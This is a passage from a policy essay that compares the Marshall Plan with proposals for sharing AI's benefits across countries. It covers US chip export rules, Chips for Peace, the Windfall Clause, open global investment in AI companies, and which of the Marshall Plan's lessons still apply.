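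The leader and the recipient would weigh these costs differently. For a recipient that bore a hundredth of the damage from the dangerous model, the downloadable version would cost $0.6 million and the hosted version about $20 million. The recipient would therefore want the download, which the leader would refuse to provide. Both positions would be reasonable, which is one reason the argument is hard to settle with evidence about risk.

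### The chip rule of November 2026

The United States took a new position on this trade-off on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand. The government's stated reason is the risk of diversion, in which chips sold to one country end up serving another. Less than a year earlier, Singapore was among the first countries to join Pax Silica.

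Qualifying customers with headquarters or a parent company in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement, provided that the exporter reports the sale. A qualifying American company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian company would need. This may well reduce diversion, because American companies are easier for the US government to supervise. It also pushes Malaysia towards renting compute from foreigners instead of owning it.

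The rule also covers data centres anywhere in the world that provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, roughly what 760 of Nvidia's older H100 chips provide. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop anyone from using remote access to get round existing limits on shipping chips.

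This closely resembles section 117(d). In 1948 the ECA was supposed to refuse steel that would become ball bearings for Poland, and in 2026 the Commerce Department can refuse chips that would produce computing power for China. But once steel had reached Italy, the ECA's main weapon was to refuse the next shipment, whereas the 2026 rule still applies to chips after delivery. An owner who later decides to serve Chinese customers above the threshold needs American permission, even if that owner played no part in the original sale.

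Washington has also removed some restrictions. The new 2026 rule formally ended most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration had never enforced. As the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it, the Diffusion Rule would have sorted all countries into three groups, with almost no limits on a small set of close allies. It would also have controlled exports of the parameters of advanced models, a category of control that the 2026 rule abolished. For now, the American rules are strictest about chips, which inspectors can count.

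### Help that is safer to give

Some kinds of help may avoid the worst of the trade-off. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with narrow applications that improve health care, public services or farming, because these raise fewer dual-use concerns. A model that identifies cassava disease from a photograph is comparable to radioisotopes in nuclear sharing, in that a leader can give it away and the recipient can keep it with little worry about misuse.

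Narrow models can be unsafe too, for example those that design proteins or viruses. Dennis and colleagues also doubt that a leader can easily separate an AI system's useful abilities from those that matter for national security, and they warn that the abilities left to share might not be worth much. For example, a country that wants general-purpose AI for its whole economy will not be satisfied with an app for growing crops.

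Some American advocates of sharing AI applications hope it will make other countries less interested in having their own frontier computing power. CNAS (2025), a security think tank in Washington, recommended supporting useful AI applications abroad partly "to reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute". It also advised safeguards on data centres in the Gulf, so that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could not overtake the United States in compute. CNAS states this strategy openly, and a recipient that read the paper would learn that the applications were offered partly to discourage it from seeking more advanced capabilities of its own.

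Even some defensive tools can be used to do harm. A model that finds weaknesses in a hospital's software can help an attacker as well as the hospital. The leader can run the model itself and send the hospital the repairs. This gives the recipient lasting protection, but the recipient learns little about finding the next weakness and has to trust the leader to report every weakness it finds.

Access to compute that the supplier monitors does more to build the recipient's capacity. A cloud provider could classify the jobs on its machines to check that nobody was training a high-risk model. Local engineers would gain experience, and the recipient would own what they built. As with leased reactor fuel, however, the supplier can decline to renew the arrangement.

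Recipients may also dislike being monitored. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposal for verifying the ban on biological weapons because it might have exposed companies' confidential information. An AI leader would be asking Kenya to accept similar scrutiny. Techniques that confirm how someone has used a chip without revealing their data might help, but O'Keefe, writing in 2024, did not know how well they would withstand a capable adversary.

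Cash is safe to give in itself, but a government can spend it on chips, so the dual-use problem would have to be handled through export licences. A leading AI country could give money generously and still restrict a short list of dangerous goods, much as the United States did in 1948. This would work well for recipients that mainly want hospitals, but those that want their own frontier AI would be unable to buy it even with enough money.

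### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe tries to make the restrictions acceptable by requiring the states that gain most from AI to help the other members, especially poorer ones. An international body would set standards, and each state would put them into its own law. Experts and fellow members would check compliance, and a state that broke the rules could lose access to frontier chips and software.

Wasil and colleagues find that existing agreements already work partly like this. The IAEA helps its members with nuclear energy, and the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons helps its members with peaceful chemistry. This help gives states a reason to join and something to lose.

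O'Keefe identifies the central difficulty, which is that sharing has to empower recipients and also be "robust to their defection", so that a state can't collect chips and model parameters and then leave the arrangement with them. O'Keefe does not claim to know how to do both. The forms of sharing include subsidised access to models, computing capacity reserved for a country's use, help with adapting models to local needs, training, and cash. Access and reserved capacity are robust because the supplier can end them, but this again leaves the recipient dependent on the supplier. A recipient that leaves keeps any training and cash it has received, but not a frontier model.

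The plan would at least give recipients some say. O'Keefe wants them "in the driver's seat" in deciding which benefits would be attractive, and suggests that the export controls could begin as a new CoCom, with procedures to restrain the most powerful members from acting alone. No such procedures protected foreign users of Fable 5 in June 2026. The original CoCom governments bargained over their lists, and the United States had to accept less than it wanted. But shared control can also prevent action. The Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, decides by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has used this rule to block updates to the arrangement's control lists.

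The threat of expulsion has weakened since O'Keefe wrote. The threat depends on the members' control of chips, and in 2024 the United States and its allies contributed more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. China has since made capable open-weight models widely available, so an expelled state could still run those models on the chips it owned. It would fall behind the frontier, but that is a mild penalty for a country that wants AI mainly for its clinics and tax offices.

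O'Keefe also concedes that the plan works best if private companies develop most frontier AI and governments regulate them in good faith. Governments may go easier on national champions, and would probably find it even harder to regulate AI they were building for their own armed forces. A recipient might then have to let inspectors into its data centres on behalf of a leader whose own military AI no outsider could inspect.

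## Is there an AI surplus to share, and who owns it?

Congress funded the Marshall Plan from general government revenue, whether or not any American industry had profits to spare. Plans to share the gains from AI usually assume that AI itself will produce a surplus. If it does, the surplus will belong first to companies and their shareholders. In autumn 2026, two of the companies best placed to earn it, Anthropic and OpenAI, were still spending more than they took in.

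### Buying from private owners

The wheat and looms of 1948 were private property too. The ECA paid the sellers, so a firm in Prato could get a loom without an American loom maker having to donate it. Congress could do the same with AI by buying chips and subscriptions at market prices and giving them to Kenya. Private ownership becomes an obstacle when a leader wants to share something the owner isn't selling, such as its profits or a frontier model's parameters.

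Anthropic's owners now include the general public. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (Inquisitr, 2026) reports that its first public share sale, in November 2026, raised more than $81.3 billion. People who buy shares at that price expect large profits, and directors who sent most of those profits abroad would have to explain why. The directors do have some freedom, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets them weigh a public purpose against profit. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's latest quarterly accounts include $2 billion in charges for a programme that matches employees' donations.

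### What a government could give

The simplest thing for a government to share is tax revenue, which need not come from AI companies. The government can also pay part of a foreign customer's AI bill, so the customer pays less and the company still receives its full price.

The gift in an export loan is smaller than the amount lent. Suppose Washington lends a country $1 billion for ten years at 4% interest to buy American chips, when a bank would charge 7%. The country saves $30 million a year, and the ten years of savings are worth about $211 million on the day it signs. About one-fifth of the loan is therefore a gift, whereas roughly nine-tenths of Marshall aid was grants.

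A government could also give away assets it has bought. *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies* (Nazzaro, 2026) describes US government plans to invest $874 million in seven chip companies in return for minority stakes. The government had already taken 10% of the chipmaker Intel in exchange for roughly $11 billion in subsidies. But the new stakes give it no control, and it says it is taking them to get a better return for American taxpayers.

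A government that took over an AI company could share anything the company had, including the parameters of its models. The philosopher Nick Bostrom objects to nationalisation in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), a paper on who should own artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. American nationalisation would exclude the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States from ownership. They would receive only what the US government later chose to share.

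### Selling with government help

The main American programme for spreading AI abroad sells it. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invited groups of companies to offer packages covering everything from chips to finished applications. At least 51% of the hardware's value should normally be American. US officials present the packages to foreign buyers as a menu and may help with introductions, export licences and referrals for government finance, though the rules guarantee none of this. Training for local workers is optional. Under the 1948 Act, by contrast, each recipient had to promise to raise its own production.

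Companies submitted 78 applications to the US government's AI exports programme, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November the Commerce Department chose the first 33 groups for the programme, which it was by then calling the American SI Exports Program, for "Super Intelligence". *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that a second phase, for companies seeking help with a single deal, opened on 30 November. *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the government should use the programme as economic statecraft, rather than to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway.

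OpenAI for Countries, launched in May 2025, is also closer to a sale. OpenAI offered to help governments build data centres at home and adapt ChatGPT for their citizens. In return, it expected partner countries to also invest in Stargate, its own data centre project. Marshall aid did not require France to invest in American industry.

Sometimes Washington gives permission to buy chips. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) says the department will authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies run there, and up to 100,000 are for Qatar's national AI company. The chips will cost tens of billions of dollars, and Qatar must accept American security rules. Because Qatar's company will have its own chips, the deal may build more capacity there than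 a free subscription would build in Kenya, which can't afford the same deal.

### A Marshall Plan at today's size

The Marshall Plan's cost as a share of the American economy fell quickly. The table compares its funding with US output at the time, then applies the same share to 2026 output of about $32 trillion.

| Period | Funding, at a yearly rate | Share of US output | Same share in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
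| April 1948 to June 1949 | $5.0 billion | 1.8% | $580 billion |
| July 1949 to June 1950 | $4.1 billion | 1.5% | $470 billion |
| July 1950 to June 1951 | $2.3 billion | 0.7% | $225 billion |

Over the whole period the average was about 1.3%, which would be roughly $420 billion a year now. Actual proposals are much smaller. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes a proposed $250 million fund linked to a new Pax Silica declaration, which is less than a thousandth of that annual sum.

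The two leading specialist AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, could not pay for it either. These are their results for July to September 2026, from Nolan's article on Anthropic, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) and *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
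| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |

At that rate, their combined revenue is $108 billion a year. If they handed over all of it and paid none of their bills, they would cover about a quarter of the programme. The total is approximate because the companies count revenue differently. According to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report, Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

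Anthropic is close to breaking even. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter, and it blames the latest loss mainly on expensive short-term contracts for compute. Without share-based pay and the donation charges, it would have earned $2.6 billion, about 15% of revenue. A full year of earnings at that rate would fund a Marshall-sized programme for nine days.

So these accounts show no large surplus today, though AI may be creating a good deal of value elsewhere. Much of what the two companies spend becomes income for chip designers such as Nvidia, which is very profitable, and many customers get more value from a model than they pay for it.

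The United States also doesn't need an AI surplus to be generous. It spent 1.3% of its output on aid to Europe when Americans were much poorer than they are now, so a country that leads in AI and promises to share once AI has made it rich is choosing to wait.

Taxes on AI profits alone could fund a programme of this size only after enormous growth. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, the programme would need $2 trillion of taxable profit a year, even if all the tax went abroad. If AI companies kept 30% of their revenue as profit, they would need revenue of about $6.7 trillion, or 62 times what Anthropic and OpenAI take in now. Their revenue would reach that level in about six years if it doubled every year. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in the past year, but its quarterly growth has slowed from 144% to 47%, and no company has kept up such growth at anywhere near that size.

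If AI made the American economy ten times larger, $420 billion would be 0.13% of output. Bostrom notes that in a big enough boom, foreign aid worth a fraction of 1% of national income could make a huge difference to everyone on Earth. But he doubts that this would reassure other countries beforehand, since nobody knows how governments or rich people would behave after such a change.

### Cheap copies and scarce chips

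The best reason to think that AI could be easier to share than Marshall goods is that copying a model's parameters costs almost nothing and leaves the original working, whereas every ton of wheat the United States sent to Italy left Americans with a ton less. Dennis and colleagues observe that software tends to spread more easily than physical technology, and that companies already offered ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in most countries by early 2025.

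Running the copy still takes chips and electricity. If each of Qatar's 300,000 chips used 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, they would need 450 megawatts day and night, roughly a quarter of all the electricity Kenya generates. A company that is short of compute also has to turn away paying work to serve a ministry for free. Anthropic has promised to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within a year, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

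The results of AI work are often easier to share than the AI itself, though their owners don't have to allow copying. A clinic in Mombasa can use a repaired program or a translated medical manual without any advanced chips. A new drug design is also easy to copy, but somebody still has to manufacture the drug, and a patent may limit who can.

Competition also spreads some of the gains without a government programme. Anthropic says price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, and presumably some of those savings went to foreign customers. But lower prices leave less profit to tax or give away. If competition keeps AI cheap, most of the benefit will go to those who can use it, and countries without reliable electricity will get little from either low prices or a share of profits.

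### The Windfall Clause

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, a promise by AI companies to share their profits if those profits become enormous. Companies are meant to sign it while such profits still look unlikely. Signing then costs shareholders little, because they will probably never have to pay.

Suppose a company promises 1% of the part of its annual profits that falls between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% of any profits above that. With world output at about $120 trillion, it would owe nothing until it earned more than $120 billion a year. If it earned $2 trillion, it would owe about $171 billion, or two-fifths of a Marshall-sized programme. Anthropic and OpenAI would owe nothing at present.

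The company's shareholders would pay, since money that goes to recipients can't go to them. Making the promise a binding contract would partly ease the commitment problem, because a court can enforce a contract against a company more easily than against a powerful state. But the company might move its best business to a firm that had not signed, or keep its profits low by spending on data centres. Its home government could also tax the profits first or block payments abroad.

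The Windfall Clause would give recipients no say in what the company built, whom it served, or whether it obeyed an order like the one that cut foreigners off from Fable 5. It is therefore benefit sharing in Justen's sense, and does little to address a country's worries about American power.

### Letting foreigners own shares

Bostrom's alternative is to let people and governments around the world buy shares in the companies that develop the most advanced AI. He calls this open global investment and thinks the present system already comes fairly close. Even America's rivals, such as China, could invest, perhaps up to 20% of a company for any one country. Shareholders would share in the company's profits and have a reason to want it to succeed, which might make them a little less eager to race against it. Bostrom accepts that this would not persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects.

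Here the recipients have to pay for their shares. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, so 1% of the company costs about $15 billion, around two-fifths of what Kenya's government spends in a year. Bostrom suggests that charities and governments could buy shares for people too poor to invest.

He also argues that open ownership would be fairer than nationalisation. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. He puts it at about 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership and 0.96 for a project that all Americans owned equally. Open ownership would be less unequal, but either arrangement would leave most of the world with almost nothing.

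Shares can carry votes, so this model offers some control, though perhaps very little. In Bostrom's illustration, anyone can buy class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class B shares carry 10 votes and class C shares 1,000, and a company could reserve both for citizens of countries that accept rules on responsible AI. If a company had 900 million class A shares, 90 million class B and 10 million class C, the class C holders would own 1% of the company and have 85% of the votes. A country that bought a fifth of the company in class A shares would have 1.7% of the votes.

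*Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that Anthropic's seven founders keep 50.1% of the shareholder vote, while a separate trust can appoint most of the board. These rules may protect the company's mission from impatient investors, but they also prevent any foreign government from buying control of the company on the stock market.

The host government could cancel much of what foreign owners had bought by nationalising the company, taxing it punitively or forcing them to sell. Bostrom wants laws and treaties against this, and would put some data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if Washington broke its word. He also hopes that rich and influential American shareholders would defend everyone's property rights along with their own. That protection could be stronger than a diplomatic promise, but it would not guarantee access to the technology. In Bostrom's model,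 the host government can still stop the company from selling its best AI abroad, so a Kenyan pension fund could collect dividends from an AI that Kenyans weren't allowed to use.

A leader that wanted to make a real gift could buy the shares itself and give them away. OpenAI has been raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to the Straits Times report. One year of a Marshall-sized programme would cost $420 billion, which would buy about 15% of both OpenAI and Anthropic at their current valuations, if the purchase didn't drive up the price. Recipients would then own a claim on AI's future profits before anyone knew how large they would be, and American taxpayers would pay for it.

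## Which lessons of the Marshall Plan still apply?

Writers commonly draw six lessons from the Marshall Plan. Two of them, preferring grants to loans and transferring skills as well as goods, apply to AI unchanged. Three apply only under certain conditions: letting recipients draw up the programme, setting an end date, and requiring recipients to cooperate with one another. The sixth, that a donor can openly serve its own interest, mostly does not apply, because an AI leader wants to stay ahead and its partners have little reason to want that too.

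### What economists think made it work

The economic historian Barry Eichengreen has both made comparisons to the Marshall Plan and warned against them. In *Lessons from the Marshall Plan*, a note for the World Bank, Eichengreen (2010) lists several calls for new Marshall Plans, including his own, "A Marshall Plan for the East". He then gives reasons to doubt that the original aid did much. The industrial slump of 1947 was largely German. Output in Germany's three western zones was at 34% of its 1938 level, while the other recipients' combined output had already reached 105%. Europeans' own savings also paid for most of the investment during the Marshall years.

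Eichengreen thinks the politics mattered at least as much. Governments had to balance their budgets, stabilise their currencies and lift price controls, and the aid made these reforms less painful. Crafts (2011) similarly compares the plan to the World Bank's structural adjustment programmes, which lend money in return for economic reforms. The German Marshall Fund's *Why It Is So Hard to Repeat the Marshall Plan* calls it a "fundamental error" to think that large sums of government money were the essence of the plan.

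If they are right, an AI leader that matched the plan's size but ignored its terms would copy the less important part. But Eichengreen also expects several of the plan's strengths to be hard to reproduce. Above all, the recipients had educated workers, secure property rights and the rule of law, which a donor can't supply. The lessons therefore apply best to countries that already have capable institutions, which many of the countries with the least AI lack.

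### Let recipients draw up the programme

Marshall (1947), in *Address given by George Marshall (Harvard, 5 June 1947)*, said it would be "neither fitting nor efficacious" for Washington to design Europe's recovery alone. Sixteen governments met in Paris that summer and formed a committee, which reported in September. According to the Congressional Research Service, the committee first estimated that Europe would run a deficit of about $29 billion with the dollar area over four years, and asked the United States for $19 billion. President Truman proposed about $17 billion, and the countries eventually received about $13 billion.

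American officials helped shape the request too. They feared getting a list of wants with no plan, so they made the committee add commitments on production, currencies and trade before accepting its report. Once the aid began, each country submitted a plan for ending its need for aid, and the ECA changed the mix of goods as requests came in. American officials preferred free competition, but as Eichengreen notes, they let France keep its national economic planning and Italy its state holding companies.

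The Europeans therefore wrote the programme within limits set by the country that was paying. Their role was still valuable, because a government is more likely to carry out reforms it has proposed itself. *A Modern Marshall Plan for Ukraine* (Conley, 2022) recommends for much the same reason that Ukraine lead its own reconstruction, with donors supporting and monitoring the work.

Two differences weaken the lesson for AI. A French official in 1947 knew what a coal mine needed, but a health minister today may not know what next year's models will do, and the supplier has a much better idea. Recipients may also ask for what the leader least wants to give. The Europeans asked for help with steel and got rolling mills, but an AI leader would almost certainly refuse a request for the parameters of its best model.

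The leader of an AI version would need to say at the start what it won't provide, so that nobody spends a year planning around it. It should also pay for technical advisers whom the recipients choose. In the American AI export programme, by contrast, companies assemble packages and foreign governments choose among them. This suits a government that already knows it wants a data centre, but it starts from what the companies have to sell.

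### Set an end date, but for what?

Eichengreen calls the Marshall Plan "self-extinguishing". A temporary agency ran it for four years, partly because Senator Robert Taft and others did not want the United States to become permanently entangled in Europe. The deadline made recipients think about life after aid. The size of the dollar shortage showed whether they were becoming able to manage without aid. Europe's gold and dollar deficit fell from over $8 billion in 1947 to $4.5 billion in 1949, and was roughly zero by the first half of 1953.

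The date was less firm than this suggests. Congress authorised the money one year at a time, so recipients expected four years of aid but were never guaranteed it. The United States suspended aid to Britain in December 1950, eighteen months early, and Ireland, Sweden and Portugal left the programme over the following months. Other countries kept receiving money under another name. France received $525 million in grants for 1952–53, half of it to support defence. The British case is good evidence that a country can stop relying on aid, but the French case shows that a donor will keep paying if it has a new reason to.

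An end date made sense for the Marshall Plan because Europe could finish recovering. A country that uses AI in its clinics will need it indefinitely. If the aid is hosted access and all of it stops on the end date, setting that date in advance only gives the recipient notice of when its clinics will stop working properly.

The solution is to end the subsidy on a set date while the service continues. Suppose a ministry uses an AI service that costs $10 million a year. A donor pays the whole bill in the first year and 25 percentage points less each year after that. The table shows what the ministry pays, in millions of dollars.

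| Year | Donor's share | Ministry pays if the price stays the same | Ministry pays if the price falls 20% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 50% | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 25% | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 0% | 10.0 | 4.1 |

The ministry can budget for either column. It can also decide in the third year that the service isn't worth the money and begin to withdraw while someone else still pays half the bill. Eichengreen admires this discipline in the original Marshall Plan.

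The ministry would need two further promises. The first is a right to keep buying after the fifth year, with enough notice of any cut-off to switch to an alternative. If switching takes eighteen months, six months' notice is too little. The second is a limit on the price, because otherwise a supplier could treat the aid as an introductory offer and charge much more once the ministry depended on it.

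A set end date therefore works for money, training and data centre construction, but not for hosted access. Another way to cover the later bills would be to give recipients assets that keep producing income, such as shares in AI companies.

The programme would also need a way to measure whether it had finished. The Marshall countries had a fixed target, which was to produce 30% more industrial goods than in 1938. A country that aims to catch up with the AI frontier may never do so, because the frontier keeps moving. A better target would be the share of a public service that the country could keep running, at an acceptable standard, on systems it controls or can afford.

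### Prefer grants to loans

Ritschl notes that American officials kept Marshall loans small to avoid adding to Europe's shortage of dollars. The loans had easy terms, with 2.5% interest and up to 35 years to repay. Even so, in 1949 Congress cut the amount reserved for loans from $1 billion to $150 million.

Poorer countries would face the same problem with AI. A diagnostic model in a Kenyan clinic may save many lives, but it earns no dollars. AI equipment also ages faster than most of what Europe bought. Suppose a government borrows $100 million for chips that are useful for five years and repays the loan in equal instalments over ten. After five years it still owes $50 million for chips that are nearly worthless. If it borrows another $100 million to replace them, it owes $150 million but has only $100 million worth of working chips.

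A loan is more reasonable for a power station, which will probably outlast the debt. A rich country like Qatar doesn't need grants. But for a poor country's chips and training, the case for grants is at least as strong as it was in 1948. Borrowing to pay for a subscription is worse than borrowing for chips, because the country has nothing left when the subscription ends.

The main argument against grants is that donors won't pay for them. The United Nations asks rich countries to spend 0.7% of national income on aid, and Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded that target in 2023. A leader that offers only loans may be offering all that its voters will accept. But limited support for aid is a reason to run a smaller programme of grants for equipment that countries can maintain, rather than leave them with large debts for equipment they can't.

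The counterpart fund would also be useful for AI. A government that received $10 million worth of chips could set aside the same value in its own currency to pay for the technicians and electricity needed to run them. In 1948, the money often came from the firms that bought the American goods. A clinic that treats patients for free has no sales income to contribute, so the government would have to raise the money through taxes, and the poorest countries might need to match only part of the grant.

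### Transfer skills as well as goods

Eichengreen (2022) credits the Marshall Plan with helping Europe to "leapfrog a generation technologically". This took know-how as well as better machines. A US Senate staff member reported in 1951 that a Renault still took four times as many hours of work to build as a Chevrolet, even though French industry was more productive than that of several other Marshall countries. The ECA paid for study tours, and it also sent experts to Europe and set up productivity centres in almost every participating country so that firms whose managers had not travelled could learn too.

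By the end of 1951, all this had cost a little over $30 million, or about $5,000 for each European visitor (roughly $54,000 in 2017 money). Training engineers for AI would probably cost more, but even at $100,000 each, training 10,000 would cost $1 billion, about a quarter of one per cent of one year's spending on a Marshall-sized programme.

The lesson about training needs the least change. The Italian firms that received management training were still benefiting fifteen years later, and people can keep a skill after a supplier switches off a model. AI skills may go out of date sooner than factory management skills, so the training would have to be repeated. Some trained engineers would emigrate. A donor could reduce this loss by paying part of the salaries of those who stay for a few years, which would still cost much less than chips.

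A recipient mostly needs people who can run an open-weight model, test whether it works in Swahili, repair the systems around it, and tell a minister when a contract is a bad deal. A leader might object that it would be training competitors, but none of these skills requires the secret methods that companies use to train frontier models.

### Make recipients cooperate with one another

Congress wrote into the 1948 Act that American aid should depend on continued cooperation among the participating countries. On 16 April 1948, those countries founded the Organisation for European Economic Cooperation (OEEC) to run a joint programme. The OEEC's convention, published by CVCE, set the goal of a satisfactory level of economic activity "without extraordinary outside assistance". The United States took part in the OEEC's work but did not join.

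The ECA then asked the OEEC to recommend how to divide the aid, which gave each government a reason to examine its neighbours' claims. Time's *Corrective Lurch* describes how the first attempt nearly failed. The OEEC proposed $364 million for the American and British zones of Germany, which in return would give other members $90 million in exports. General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, thought this too low, and his representative refused to accept it. The other governments appealed to Averell Harriman, the Marshall Plan's senior official in Europe. They settled on $414 million, with $10 million in exports to be given in return, so the zones' net share rose from $274 million to $404 million.

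That October, Belgium's prime minister handed Harriman a 70-page programme for the year, according to Papers Past's *First Report on United States Aid for Europe*. Britain objected to the shares of aid proposed for the following year. The governments asked a Belgian and a French official to work out new shares, which every delegation accepted. The ECA then insisted on holding back $150 million for colonial development and freer trade.

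The Europeans divided the aid themselves, except when the Americans intervened. Dividing it still helped them cooperate on other things, including trade. They removed half of their quota restrictions on imports from one another by the end of 1949, and three-quarters by February 1951.

The countries that might receive AI aid have less to gain from one another than the Marshall Plan countries did. French steelworks needed German coke, but a Kenyan clinic's software does little for a clinic in Brazil. Joint work makes sense where countries can share the costs, as in buying compute, testing models for safety, or collecting data in a language several of them speak.

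The larger difference is that the United States wanted the countries it helped to unite, and an AI leader may not. Congress made European unity an explicit policy in 1949, and the United States even accepted a payments system that put American exporters at a disadvantage. An AI leader may prefer to deal with countries one at a time, because a group can demand better terms and might eventually build a rival system. The lesson holds only if the leader wants strong partners enough to accept harder bargaining, and otherwise the recipients will have to organise themselves.

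### Serve the donor's interest openly

Marshall openly acknowledged that the offer served American interests. He told his audience that the consequences of Europe's troubles for the American economy "should be apparent to all". He said that American policy was "directed not against any country or doctrine", but warned that governments that tried to block recovery could expect no help.

The Truman administration was even franker at home. It told Americans that the plan would prevent war, relieve suffering and open markets, and it found that the communist threat was the most persuasive argument. In early autumn 1947, only half of Americans had heard of the plan, and many of those opposed it. By December, two-thirds had heard of it and only 17% opposed it. The bill passed the Senate by 69 votes to 17 and the House by 329 to 74, in an election year when the opposition controlled Congress.

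Openness worked because the Americans and most European governments wanted the same thing. A strong French economy was good for France, and American officials could say so in Paris. Even then, openness did not make the United States popular with everyone. The journalist Theodore White wrote in 1953 that the recovery of production had "yielded no love for America" among workers where communism was entrenched.

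The corresponding speech about AI would be awkward, because a leader following the lead-then-share strategy would have to tell its partners that it is sharing AI partly so that they don't build their own. Some American strategists have said nearly this in print, but it is hard to imagine a partner country's prime minister repeating it in parliament as a reason to accept the offer. The historian Harold James (2022) warned in slides on rebuilding Ukraine that reconstruction won't work if people see the money as simply a way to advance the donor's agenda.

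Hiding the motive would be worse, because partners would eventually find out. It would be better to start with cases where the interests match. An American hospital is safer when the hospitals it exchanges data with have secure software, and a government can say so without embarrassing anyone. In other cases, the leader would have to change its aim as well as what it says, and accept partners that could manage without it.

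### Guaranteeing allies' access

The aid could sensibly end only if recipients could keep using AI afterwards. Reiners proposes that the United States guarantee its allies access to American AI, and argues that this would serve Washington too. Fear of a kill switch encourages Europeans to look for AI elsewhere, which endangers Washington's plan for a US-led AI supply to counter China. Washington accepted similar reasoning when it relaxed its chip controls on China. A guarantee would also cost American taxpayers almost nothing.

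The most serious objection is that the guarantee could stop the government from acting against a model that had suddenly proved dangerous, unless it included an emergency exception. But that exception would make the guarantee ineffective. It would have permitted the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026, which officials justified on grounds of national security.

It would help if the exception expired after, say, thirty days unless the government published its reasons and an independent panel agreed. The guarantee would still have allowed the June suspension, which lasted nineteen days, but a government could not have used the exception to pressure an ally for a year. A hospital would know it needed a fallback for about a month, which it could plan and pay for.

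American reluctance is harder to overcome. The EU asked for a guarantee and got nothing, and Reiners writes that controls on frontier models have only tightened since the G7 discussed "trusted partners" in June. A later president could also cancel a promise that Congress had not written into law. Allies should still ask, because a guarantee would take little to give and might make a threat less likely, but they would be unwise to close their own computing centres because of one.

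### Cooperating without a donor

Countries could also apply the lesson about cooperation without waiting for a leader to require it. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and many others wrote for middle-sized countries, argues that a country that adopts American or Chinese AI becomes vulnerable to the supplier it depends on, while one that avoids it falls behind. The paper proposes that these countries build frontier models together.

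The economic reasoning is sound because the cost of training a model, unlike the cost of running it, does not rise with the number of users. Ten countries can therefore train a model together for what one country would pay alone. According to the blueprint's projections, the most expensive computing cluster in 2028 will cost about $20.6 billion, and a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion. If ten countries split the cost of the cluster equally, each would pay about $2 billion.

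Members of the partnership could contribute money, computing power, data or people, and get rights to use the results in proportion to what they contribute, somewhat as they do at CERN. Researchers would work together at a few central sites, and appointed managers would make decisions without waiting for every government to agree. Members would have guaranteed access to the models, and their differing interests would make it harder for the partnership to cut anyone off.

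The blueprint's cost estimates are probably too low. They cover one cluster and one training run, whereas a competitive developer needs many experiments, failed runs and replacements. The blueprint estimates $1.1 billion for a training run, but notes that Anthropic's chief executive expected runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026. Anthropic alone now has $70 billion of commitments due within a year.

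The partners would also start far behind the United States. By the count the blueprint uses, the United States had computing clusters equivalent to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, while the other G7 countries together had the equivalent of 79,000. The EU plans to have five very large centres by 2027, each with at least 100,000 chips. If those chips were as powerful as H100s, the centres together would have about half the computing power the United States already had in 2025.

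The partnership would still depend on American companies for most of its chips. The blueprint leaves this dependence in place and says that reducing it would take a separate investment in chipmaking. The partnership would also try to attract leading researchers, and the blueprint says that 87 of the 100 most-cited come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes a Canadian who has worked in California for twenty years, so it measures how many people the partnership could try to recruit, not how many would come.

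Speed may be the greatest difficulty. Governments cooperating on AI would have to move faster than the OEEC did, since a model that arrives two years late may be of little use at the frontier. They would also have to agree on who pays, and the OEEC governments struggled even to divide aid that the United States was giving them.

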